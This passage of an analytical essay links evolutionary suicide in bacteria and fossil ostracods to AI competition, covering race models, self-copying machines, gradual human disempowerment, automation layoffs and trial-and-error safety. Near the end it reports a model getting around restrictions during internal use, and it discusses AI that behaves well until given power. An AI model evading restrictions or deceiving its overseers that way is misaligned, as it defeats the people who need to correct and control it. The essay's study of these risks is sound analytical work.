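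Laboratory cultures are small and closed, so no cells can arrive from outside to restart a population that has died out. Cheating mutants may also be unusual. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, therefore tested nine natural strains that each formed spores well alone, making them compete in every possible pair. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. In a majority, each strain harmed the other and the total number of spores fell, with whole populations wiped out in some cases. The strains came from distant places, though, and might never have met in nature.

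### Costly males in the fossil record

Fossils can show what happens to whole species over millions of years. Ostracods are small crustaceans with a hinged shell. In one large group of them, the cytheroids, males have longer shells than females because the shell has to hold large sexual organs, so researchers can tell the sexes apart even in extinct species. A large difference in shell length suggests that males devote a lot of their resources to competing to father offspring, which leaves less for survival.

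*High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (Martins, Puckett and colleagues, 2018) tracks 93 ostracod species through 71 rock samples from Mississippi, which cover 17.5 million years of the Late Cretaceous. A species missing from a sample may still have been alive, so the paper estimates both how likely a species was to survive and how likely it was to leave a fossil. It does this with a method that ecologists developed for animals they tag, release and try to recapture.

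Of the 576 statistical models compared, those in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3% of the total support. The predicted extinction rate was 0.64 per million years for species with the greatest male investment and 0.06 for those with the least. These rates correspond to expected species lifespans of 1.6 million and 15.5 million years.

This tenfold gap is between the extremes, and the model behind it already accounts for how widespread each species was and for differences between families. A second series of rocks, in Alabama, gave similar results. The measure of male investment is less certain. Martins and colleagues had no direct measurement for 24 of the 93 species and gave them the average of their relatives. *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism* (2017) warns that a difference between the sexes can also come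 from changes in females. In one genus of living cytheroids, however, the size difference correlates with the size of the male's sperm pump.

A follow-up study, *Shifts in sexual dimorphism across a mass extinction in ostracods* (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), compared species from before and after the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous. Species with very high male investment became much rarer, mainly because the surviving genera evolved away from it. That fits the earlier result. But species with very low male investment also became rarer, and the harm male competition does to a species' survival does not explain that. *Temporal shifts in ostracode sexual dimorphism* (Samuels-Fair, Martins and colleagues, 2022) found that species whose males were both much larger and much longer than the females were still rare in the late Eocene, about 30 million years after the extinction,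 but did not establish why.

Other evidence about competition for mates is mixed. Martins and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which this competition helped populations adapt, and studies of wild animals that found either a higher risk of extinction or no effect. *Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk* (Hasegawa and Arai, 2017) found a higher risk among swallows whose sexes differ in plumage, but only five of the 72 species studied were under threat.

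The ostracods are good evidence that traits which help individuals compete within a species can make the species go extinct sooner. They are weaker evidence of evolutionary suicide, because the males' traits may have only weakened a species that a change in climate or a new competitor then wiped out.

### Why the cause of an extinction is hard to prove

To show that adaptation caused a particular extinction, a researcher would have to know how a trait changed over time and how that change reduced the population, and rule out environmental change as the cause. Fossils seldom provide enough evidence to do this. For example, the role of the Irish elk's enormous antlers in its extinction is far from certain, even according to biologists who mention it as a possible case.

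Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, distinguish two outcomes of selfish competition. In a component tragedy, competition wastes some of what the group could have had, but the group survives. In a collapsing tragedy, competition destroys the resource, and the group may disappear with it. Cape honey bees can suffer a collapsing tragedy when workers stop helping and reproduce for themselves until the colony breaks down. *Melipona* bees suffer a component tragedy when too many larvae become queens, which leaves the colony with fewer workers but does not kill it.

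Their long list of examples includes only two collapses, one in microbes and one predicted by theory for fish. The list would look much the same even if collapses were common, because a collapse destroys the population that somebody would have studied. Parvinen and Dieckmann think that evolutionary suicide "may actually be rather common", and the fossil record cannot show whether they are right.

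### Extinctions that leave less selfish survivors

Evolutionary suicide could itself be a remedy, because if selfish species die out, those that remain will be less selfish. This is higher-level selection, which acts on whole populations or species because some go extinct faster than others. Haldane suggested something like it in 1939, when he wrote that a species might become so efficient that it ate up its food and starved. He thought this might explain why animals and plants are less ruthless than one would expect from Darwin's theory.

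*Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* (Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, 2007) tested the idea with two models. The first has two species that compete for similar food. Members of one species also fight each other, for instance over nesting sites, which leaves them less energy for reproduction. When that species lives alone, selection increases fighting until it takes about 9% of each animal's energy, which makes the population about 9% smaller. When the peaceful species is also present, the rise in fighting lets it drive the other to extinction before fighting reaches 9%.

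A species therefore doesn't have to destroy itself for higher-level selection to work. It is enough that infighting weakens it against a rival species.

The second model simulates many species, each with its own incentive for selfishness, meaning how much an individual can gain by fighting its own kind. A species with defensible patches of food would have a high incentive, and one whose food is thinly spread would have a low one. Selfishness evolves within each species, and a species dies out if its numbers fall too low. Some species live alone, while others live in communities where new species can form and compete with the old ones.

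In the first set of runs, the median incentive started at 3.46. Among the survivors, it was 1.65 for isolated species and 0.63 in communities. In a second set, where competition wasted a different amount, the corresponding figures were 3.47, 1.72 and 0.88. In both sets, extinction among isolated species roughly halved the median, and competition between species cut what remained by about half or more.

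This is the most serious biological reply to the argument that selection ruins populations, and it may well explain some of the restraint in nature. But an isolated species in this simulation keeps the same incentive throughout, so the median incentive fell only because species with high incentives died out.

The medians give a rough minimum for the share of species that died out. Rankin and colleagues drew the starting values from an exponential distribution, so about 28% of species began with an incentive below 1.65. Half of the survivors came from this group. Even if the whole group survived, the survivors made up at most 56% of the original species, so at least 44% of the isolated species must have died out.

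The true figure could be much higher. Rankin and colleagues repeated each simulation until they had 500 runs with at least one surviving species, so the medians exclude runs in which every species died out. That is reasonable for biologists studying what surviving species look like, but the chance of surviving at all matters more for assessing the risk to our own species.

Higher-level selection needs many populations that differ and are separate enough for some to die out while others survive. Separation also helps to limit the damage cheaters do. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* (2022) reports that cooperative bacteria can resist a cheating strain they evolved apart from, even though the cheater exploits the strain it came from.

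If the firms in a single connected civilisation together cause a permanent loss of human control, there is no second civilisation to carry on with better habits. Countries might serve as separate populations for smaller disasters. If one country banned a practice that ruined another, the first would still be there afterwards. But this protection weakens as countries come to rely on the same AI models, cloud providers and trading partners, and it would fail against a harm that crosses borders.

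People should also be wary of taking comfort in the restraint they see in nature. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko expect living organisms to have good defences against the most common kinds of cheating, because populations without them have died out. The same survivorship bias would apply to any civilisation that looked back on a long and safe history.

### How far firms resemble organisms

The biology applies only partly to firms. Like organisms, firms can gain from behaviour whose harms fall on everyone. But a firm differs from a bacterium in at least four ways, and each changes how much protection we can expect from selection.

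Unlike the consumers in the harvesting model, which respond only to what they gain now, a firm's managers can foresee a collapse. But a firm that foresees a shared loss may still do best by adding to it, as the earlier example of the far-sighted owner showed. The people who fished North Atlantic cod could think ahead, and the stock collapsed anyway. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko point out that knowledge can even make matters worse, because people pay more for an endangered species once they believe it is rare.

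Firms also copy each other, which organisms can do only to a limited extent. A firm can drop a bad practice within months, without going out of business and being replaced by a rival, so correction can be much faster than in biology. But dangerous practices that look good spread just as fast. Copying also makes firms more alike, and when they all share the same weakness, higher-level selection has less variation to act on.

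Bargaining and government set firms apart even more. People who share a resource can agree to limits and punish those who break them, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In Bali, farmers manage shared irrigation water through associations called subaks. *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons* (Lansing, Chung and colleagues, 2021) uses surveys of 20 subaks to study when such institutions hold. It reports several distinct patterns of cooperation, each with its own responses to environmental threats, so having an institution does not guarantee a particular result.

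Even a rule that would benefit everyone can be hard to agree on. Closing areas to fishing can raise catches for all fishermen, sometimes quite soon, yet fishermen have often resisted it. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko attribute this to distrust of others and to negotiators giving little weight to long-term benefits.

Some natural mechanisms keep selection from ruining the group, and some of these resemble policing. Worker bees, ants and wasps eat eggs that other workers have laid, which keeps the workers working for the colony. Legumes punish root bacteria that supply too little nitrogen. A simpler mechanism is direct harm to the individual. Parvinen and Dieckmann note that harvesting harder may hurt the harvester, which can stop selection for ever heavier harvesting before the population collapses. Similarly, if firms that delegate too much to AI ruin themselves, that could stop competition from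 pushing delegation to the point of societal catastrophe.

Policing takes effort, so each individual would rather leave it to others. Punishing those who fail to punish raises the same problem, because that takes effort too. Biologists therefore find policing easiest to explain where it takes very little effort, as when a worker insect eats another worker's egg. Supervising a bank or an AI company takes much more.

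*Myxococcus* can evolve a defence against cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024) describes an experiment in which cheaters repeatedly exploited cooperators until a new cooperative strain appeared that held the cheaters back, probably by producing a substance that inhibits them. The bacteria could develop this defence only because they survived the earlier rounds of cheating. People can agree on a rule in advance, if enough of them believe the forecast of harm.

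## How AI competition can produce losses that no market punishes

The earlier market example assumed that delegation to AI endangers everyone, without explaining how. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several explanations. In some, firms race to develop a dangerous technology because each expects its rivals to develop it anyway. In others, people gradually lose their income or influence while firms carry on as usual. Most of this work consists of models and arguments, so its conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

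### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays AGI but makes an existential catastrophe, which they call "doom", less likely. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe.

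Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its own to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does. They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the arrival of AGI has a negative expected value for them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose five equally strong firms race for a prize worth 100, and there is a 40% chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe, which costs every firm 50 whether or not it took part. Each firm's expected payoff from racing is 0.6 × 100/5 − 0.4 × 50 = −8, so all five would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out while the other four continue still faces the catastrophe and gives up its chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −20. Dziuda concludes that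 such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The expected payoff from racing is +10 for each firm if there are two firms and zero if there are three, so the critical number here is three.

A worse catastrophe would not change the decision. If it cost each firm 500, a firm could expect −188 from racing and −200 from dropping out, so racing would still be better by 12. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the shared risk also cancels out of each player's choice in a model of when to deploy AGI. The replicator equation gave a similar result, but these firms race even though they foresee the danger.

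The cancellation holds only if the danger stays the same when one firm leaves. If leaving cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 39%, a firm would gain by leaving once its loss from the catastrophe exceeded 1,200, twelve times the prize.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each firm has much more influence over the danger. Each firm chooses a level x, which for AI measures how much the system may do independently, or roughly how much is delegated to it. A higher x makes a stronger product, but above some unknown level it triggers a catastrophe for everyone. Safety depends only on the highest x in the industry, so a firm that sets its x below a rival's weakens its own product without making anyone safer. All firms therefore end up at the same level, and how safe that level can be depends on the firm that values winning most.

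In this model, a firm's chance of winning is its own x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all N firms. The exponent α measures how much a lead matters. A catastrophe costs each firm 1, and winning is worth π. If the danger rises in proportion to x, the lowest probability of catastrophe, P, at which the firms can settle satisfies

P/(1 − P) = απ(N − 1) / (N(N + π))

Suppose two firms are competing, and winning is worth a tenth as much to them as avoiding a catastrophe, so π = 0.1. When α is 3, a firm with a 10% lead in x has a 57% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe, P, is 6.7%. When α is 30, the same lead gives a 95% chance of winning, and P rises to 42%. Firms accept this much risk, even though they value avoiding catastrophe ten times as much as winning, because a small lead makes winning so much more likely.

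A third firm lowers the risk slightly, from 6.7% to 6.1% when α is 3. With more rivals, a little extra recklessness is less likely to win the contest, while a catastrophe remains almost as bad for the firm as before. The 2026 model, which Polborn also worked on, implies the opposite about additional firms. So economists cannot say in general that more competitors mean more danger, although in both models two rivals take more risk than a single developer would.

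Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms deploy too early when the first mover gains a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are alike. But a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that, under some plausible assumptions, each side would rather not build if the other doesn't, so whether they race depends on what each believes about the other. UChicago Harris reports that in the 2026 model, rivals slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution.

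The case for a ruinous race is strongest if one firm takes most of the prize and no firm can reduce the danger much by leaving. Nobody knows the value of the prize or the probability of catastrophe, so nobody can say whether today's AI industry is past the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think their model helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It may, but a company head who believes their own firm is safer than its rivals would behave the same way.

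### Machines that make more machines

Ordinary production could also go wrong without a race. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which each firm runs one machine, which consists of hardware controlled by AI software. The firm chooses how much electricity the machine gets, and the software divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and then uses any remaining capacity to make goods. Each machine needs one replacement, so machines with h = 1 keep their number constant. In the efficient version of this economy, every machine has h = 1.

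Suppose an error in copying the software produces a few machines with h slightly above 1. They make fewer goods for people and more copies of themselves, so they multiply faster than the others. If nothing stops them, they take over, much as a gene spreads when its carriers have more offspring.

Prices can hold back overproducing machines if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. Buyers can then refuse to pay anything for the overproducing type. A firm that owns such a machine cannot sell the extra copies, so it doesn't pay for the electricity to make them, and the type stays rare or dies out. This market discipline works before any firm has failed, but it requires the right prices. If all machines sell for the same amount, firms have no reason to care which type they run, and the overproducing type spreads even though everyone can identify it.

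If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, the economy's only stable outcome is one where machines make only machines and people's consumption falls to zero. Ely and Szentes's main result is that the same happens when buyers can tell machines apart almost perfectly.

To see why, suppose buyers measure how many copies each machine made, with an error of up to a in either direction. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading never exceeds 1 + a. Suppose also that buyers scrap every copy from a machine whose reading is higher than that. A machine that makes h copies then multiplies, in each generation, by

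h × (chance that its reading is at most 1 + a)

This is greater than 1 for a small enough excess, no matter how precise the measurement is, because the number of extra copies grows in proportion to the excess, while the chance of detection at first grows much more slowly.

For example, let a be 0.1, and suppose that the likelihood of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at a. A machine that makes 1.01 copies has a 0.5% chance of detection, so its type is multiplied by 1.01 × 0.995 each generation. That is growth of about 0.5%, which doubles the type relative to normal machines in about 140 generations. If the measurement is ten times as precise, even the fastest-growing type needs about 14,000 generations to double.

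The theorem describes where the economy ends up, but how long it takes to get there could matter more. If a generation of machines lasts a year, 140 generations leave plenty of time to invent better tests. If software copies itself every day, 140 generations take less than five months.

The proof also assumes that errors close to the limit are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of detecting the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and its type would shrink. So the claim that any imperfection leads to disaster is less general than it sounds.

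The model optimistically assumes that people can always unplug a machine. It also makes two pessimistic assumptions, that nobody can rewrite the software and that no government will step in when consumption starts to fall. Ely and Szentes mention robots that build robots and AI systems that help train other AI systems as early forms of self-copying, but people still choose which of these to build.

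In the model, the economy can fail without any firm failing, which adds to the case against relying on selection. Firms break even whether machines make plenty of goods for people or none. At the end, no firm is worse run than its rivals, so removing firms would not help.

### Losing influence while every firm prospers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to society as a whole, arguing that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and AI systems never coordinate to seize power.

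Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people at all. They think voting, strikes and consumer choice matter less than the fact that institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

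If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions depend less on people. Strikes have little force when employers can run more copies of an AI system, and boycotts have less when consumers hold a smaller share of the money.

Competition pushes firms to hand control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand over control, possibly until they can no longer compete. Firm-level selection would still work as usual, but it would remove the firms that had kept people in charge.

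Suppose people direct 95% of a country's spending and AI systems direct 5%. People's spending grows at 2% a year, while AI systems' spending, on things such as data centres and power plants, grows at 10%. After 50 years, people spend 2.7 times as much as before but direct only 30% of the total. Firms that sell to people have grown, and firms that sell to AI systems have grown much more. Customers have no complaints, and investors who read the firms' accounts would see a boom.

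Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people are richer than before but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities. By then, people would have many harms to complain about but would have lost the economic power that once made firms and governments listen.

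Kulveit and colleagues argue that government remedies, such as taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Companies enriched by AI could also spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Citizens who lost influence in one area would then find it harder to recover influence in the others, which is the main reason to think the loss could be irreversible.

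The argument assumes that institutions were, as Kulveit and colleagues put it, "fairly aligned" with human preferences to begin with. A critic can object that many governments and markets already serve a small minority, and that AI would only continue an old trend. If most people already have little influence, they have less of it to lose.

Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They claim only that some mechanisms keep institutions and people in some degree of alignment, not that institutions satisfy people completely or treat them justly. This weaker claim is enough for much of their argument. A government that serves its people badly may still be unable to starve them, because it needs their work, and AI could remove that limit.

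The objection is a bigger problem for attempts to measure the loss of influence, because without an agreed starting point it is hard to tell how much people have lost and how much of the loss is due to AI. The objection also gives no reason to expect a safer future, since institutions that already ignore most people are unlikely to protect them from losing more influence.

This route to catastrophe requires AI that can replace people in nearly all important work, and voters who do not stop the process while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this possibility with reasoning and historical comparisons, which make it plausible but do not show how likely it is. Bankruptcy counts would not reveal this process. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

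### A milder case: too many layoffs

Layoffs show on a smaller scale how firms can harm one another when each acts sensibly. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the industry shares the lost sales.

Let w be the wage for a job and c the cost of having AI do it, so that the firm saves s = w − c. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job then costs the industry

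ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in lost sales. With N equal firms, the firm that automates the job bears only ℓ/N of this. Automation also gets harder as it proceeds, at a rate k. A firm looking after its own profit automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while all the firms together would do best at (s − ℓ)/k. The difference between the two is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

If an industry has seven firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, then s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35, with w and k both set to 1. Each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although all of them would earn more if every firm stopped at 35%.

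| What the seven firms do | Change in one firm's profit, as a share of its original wage bill | Change in each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All automate 35% | +6.1% | +6.1% |
| All automate 65% | +1.6% | +1.6% |
| One automates 35%, six automate 65% | −2.9% | +3.1% |

When all seven firms automate 65% of their jobs, they lose about three quarters of the profit they could have gained together, and workers' total income falls by 45.5% instead of 24.5%. But the market punishes restraint, because a firm that holds back alone turns a small gain into a loss and makes its rivals richer.

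Removing firms would not solve the problem either. If five of the seven closed, the formula implies that the remaining two would each automate 52.5% of their jobs, still well above 35%. Only a monopolist would bear the full loss of sales and stop at the level best for the industry. Better AI makes the problem worse in this model, because if AI also produces more than a worker does, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals. None gains any, since they all do the same.

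These results depend heavily on η. If displaced workers soon found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, the excess automation would disappear, and if the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. Past waves of automation eventually created new work, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting income losses.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the gap narrows if they do. In the wider economy, owners' extra savings could lower interest rates and fund investment that replaces the lost demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this offset fails when rates are already near zero or workers' losses are permanent, so their result is most convincing for a fast transition in which few people find comparable work.

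So far there is little sign of layoffs on that scale. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, but a large cut at one firm doesn't show that an industry has automated too much. Mass layoffs together with falling profits across an industry would be better evidence, since a technology that lowers costs should normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural weakness, not a crisis already under way.

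An industry could survive this kind of loss and learn from it, so it is much less serious than a permanent loss of human control. But learning alone would not prevent it, because every firm in the model already knows exactly how many sales the industry will lose from its layoffs. Each firm goes ahead anyway because its rivals will bear most of the loss.

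## The case for trial and error

Even when firms knowingly cause a shared loss, a society that survives it can investigate what went wrong and change the rules under which firms compete. Some writers on risk think this is how people have usually made dangerous technologies safe. In their view, most harm comes in small amounts, societies learn from it, and trying to foresee every danger makes them less safe as well as poorer. If these writers are right, it matters much less that nobody can learn from a final catastrophe, because people will already have learned from the failures before it.

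### Wildavsky against "trial without error"

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), explained why taking risks can make life safer. He compared anticipation, which means trying to prevent hazards that people suspect but have not yet met, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and learning from them. In his medical examples, from the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a government that bans a drug is practising anticipation, while an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases makes a society resilient.

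Wildavsky had worked out much of this nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* that he wrote within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that anyone who said the accident proved the industry had taken too many risks was in effect demanding "No trials without guarantees against error". Nobody can give such a guarantee for something new, so the demand would stop new activities of every kind, and Wildavsky wrote that the steam engine would never have met it.

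Part of his case is that using a technology reveals which dangers matter. Possible harms vastly outnumber the ones that occur, so a planner who wants to prevent them all has to rule out one hypothetical after another. Early models of a technology are rarely reliable, but their users discover faults that later designers can remove. With fewer trials, more of those faults remain.

Suppose a fault causes one failure in every 1,000 uses. A test of 100 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while 5,000 uses by customers have a better than 99% chance. If each customer uses the product once a day and the firm takes a week to find and repair the fault, 1,000 customers will suffer about seven failures and a million customers about 7,000. It is therefore best to find faults while a technology has few users and can do little damage.

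Caution also has drawbacks. Wildavsky argued that resources spent on remote dangers are no longer available for actual ones, and that more expensive energy harms poor people's health as well as their incomes. Strict precautions favour large organisations, because small ones cannot afford them. The industry then becomes more uniform, so a danger that the precautions missed can hit all of it at once. Badly designed safety rules could therefore help turn the failures of individual firms into shared losses.

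The American Enterprise Institute (2024) drew on Wildavsky's book to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The institute objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

Wildavsky did not want to rely on resilience alone. He wrote that doing so would overload people's ability to respond, and he would still have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous threats. He wanted a variety of energy sources, and would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. In *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But he thought prevention was better than resilience only if people knew what would go wrong, when, how and how much, and then acted on that knowledge.

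These conditions concern how much people know, not whether they would survive a mistake. Neither strategy works well against a danger that is both hard to predict and impossible to recover from. Wildavsky defined resilience as the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur, which requires that someone survive them. His preference for variety partly addresses this problem, since a society that does not depend on a single technology can fall back on others.

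### How steam boilers became safe

Steam boilers are a good test of Wildavsky's view. A boiler holds very hot water under pressure. If the metal gives way, much of that water turns to steam almost instantly, and the blast can destroy a ship or a factory. In 1848, the US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions had killed 2,562 people since 1816, or about eleven people per explosion.

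Those losses did not make the boats safe. An owner could lose the whole boat in an explosion, but passengers liked fast boats, and crews could go faster by raising the boiler pressure. Engineers also disagreed about what caused the explosions. Some blamed an explosive gas that they thought formed inside overheated boilers. If they had been right, lowering the pressure would not have solved the problem.

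In 1830, the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, began investigating steamboat boiler explosions with federal money. Its researchers experimented on boilers and burst some on purpose. They found no support for the gas theory and traced explosions to excessive pressure, low water, weak materials and careless operation. Experiments let them distinguish these causes, which they could not have done by examining wreckage on a river.

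In 1838 Congress required regular inspections but gave the inspectors no clear standard to apply, and the explosions continued. A much stronger law in 1852 required pressure tests, limited the working pressure on passenger steamers, made engineers obtain licences and set up a board of supervising inspectors. Deaths from explosions on these boats fell in the following years. But in 1865 the *Sultana*, a badly overloaded steamer with a recently patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died.

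The steamboat laws did not cover factories, where insurers did much of the early work on boiler safety. In Manchester, mill owners and engineers formed an association in the 1850s to inspect boilers, and companies there soon began to insure them. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance that included regular inspections. Insurers had a reason to look for cracks because they had to pay for explosions, and they saw far more boilers than any single owner did. From 1882, British law also required officials to investigate boiler explosions on land and publish their findings, so all owners could learn from one owner's accident.

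Inspection alone left gaps. Many American owners did not have to insure their boilers, and manufacturers built them to different standards. In 1905, a boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and killed 58 people. The likely cause was a crack in a joint where two plates overlapped, which an inspector could easily miss. Massachusetts set up a board in 1907 to write boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first national code, which restricted such joints. States and cities gradually wrote the code into law. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though industry was using steam at higher pressures.

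This history supports Wildavsky on one important point. Nobody could have written the 1915 code in 1816, because engineers needed a century of use to learn where boilers fail. But the failure of individual firms was only part of what made boilers safe. Explosions supplied evidence, and the cost of claims gave insurers a motive to prevent them. Investigators identified the causes, shared standards brought the remedy to firms that had never had an explosion, and the law required it of owners who would not otherwise have paid for it. Better steel and instruments also helped, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed.

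Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats among the industries that raced to the bottom on safety, along with clothing factories, meatpacking, mining and early aviation. They blame these races on companies' ability to leave others with the costs of poor safety, and say a race ends once regulation makes companies bear those costs. So even these defenders of gradual learning do not expect bankruptcies alone to make an industry safe.

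Other technologies also became safer after causing harm. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, electricity caused fires, electrocutions and public panic after Thomas Edison's power station began to light Manhattan in 1882. Cities debated abandoning it, but insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and building codes made it safer. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives road deaths as another example. They began to fall around 1970 thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, although the number of vehicles was still growing.

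### Releasing AI while it is still weak

OpenAI's safety policy includes a form of trial and error it calls "iterative deployment". The company releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says the aim is to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI argued that planning without experience is very difficult because experts' predictions about new fields are usually wrong. It also argued that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to adapt and to pass regulation while the stakes are fairly low.

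OpenAI wants to go through rounds of trial and error deliberately, with systems too weak to cause a final catastrophe. This responds directly to the argument that such a catastrophe leaves no later round in which to correct mistakes.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the assumption behind this policy. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from weaker ones, and would have to practise by treating the weaker ones with exaggerated caution. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress, with each system similar enough to the next for developers to learn something about the next one from it. On this view, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

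Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history and thought the post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a dispute about the burden of proof. OpenAI says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it may restrict some systems to trusted users or release only the systems' outputs. But a company that earns money from releases also decides when the evidence of danger is strong enough to stop one, and it does so while its rivals are releasing their own systems.

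OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a much more cautious kind of trial, involving a model that can work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they also need limited, monitored use and the power to pause or reverse it.

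The trial is a very good example of the learning from error that Wildavsky favored. However, it was useful because few people had access and someone could stop it. A firm that gives the same model to a million customers would learn faster, but it would be much less likely to keep the first serious failure small. OpenAI itself warns that failures which tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

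OpenAI does not treat learning from use as sufficient. In 2023 it wanted independent audits before the release of new systems, and said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. It later called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, relies less on developers' choices. They argue that most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, and that people adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as crime and child protection, and most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

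One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point that doctor no longer needed the warning. The tool's poor performance became clear only when hospitals used it, and patients bore the harm, but the failure was limited and other hospitals could learn from it.

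Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar to protect society from AI that misunderstands its instructions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones.

This protection would fail if an AI system behaved well in minor roles and harmfully once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and limit the damage with defences elsewhere. These methods give reason to expect progress, but safety then depends on tests that developers design in advance as well as on learning from ordinary failures.

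For dangers that nobody foresees, they recommend resilience in Wildavsky's sense, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful events and stronger defences in areas such as cybersecurity. They oppose most attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies or governments. They argue that if many products depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, which is close to Wildavsky's warning about uniform industries.

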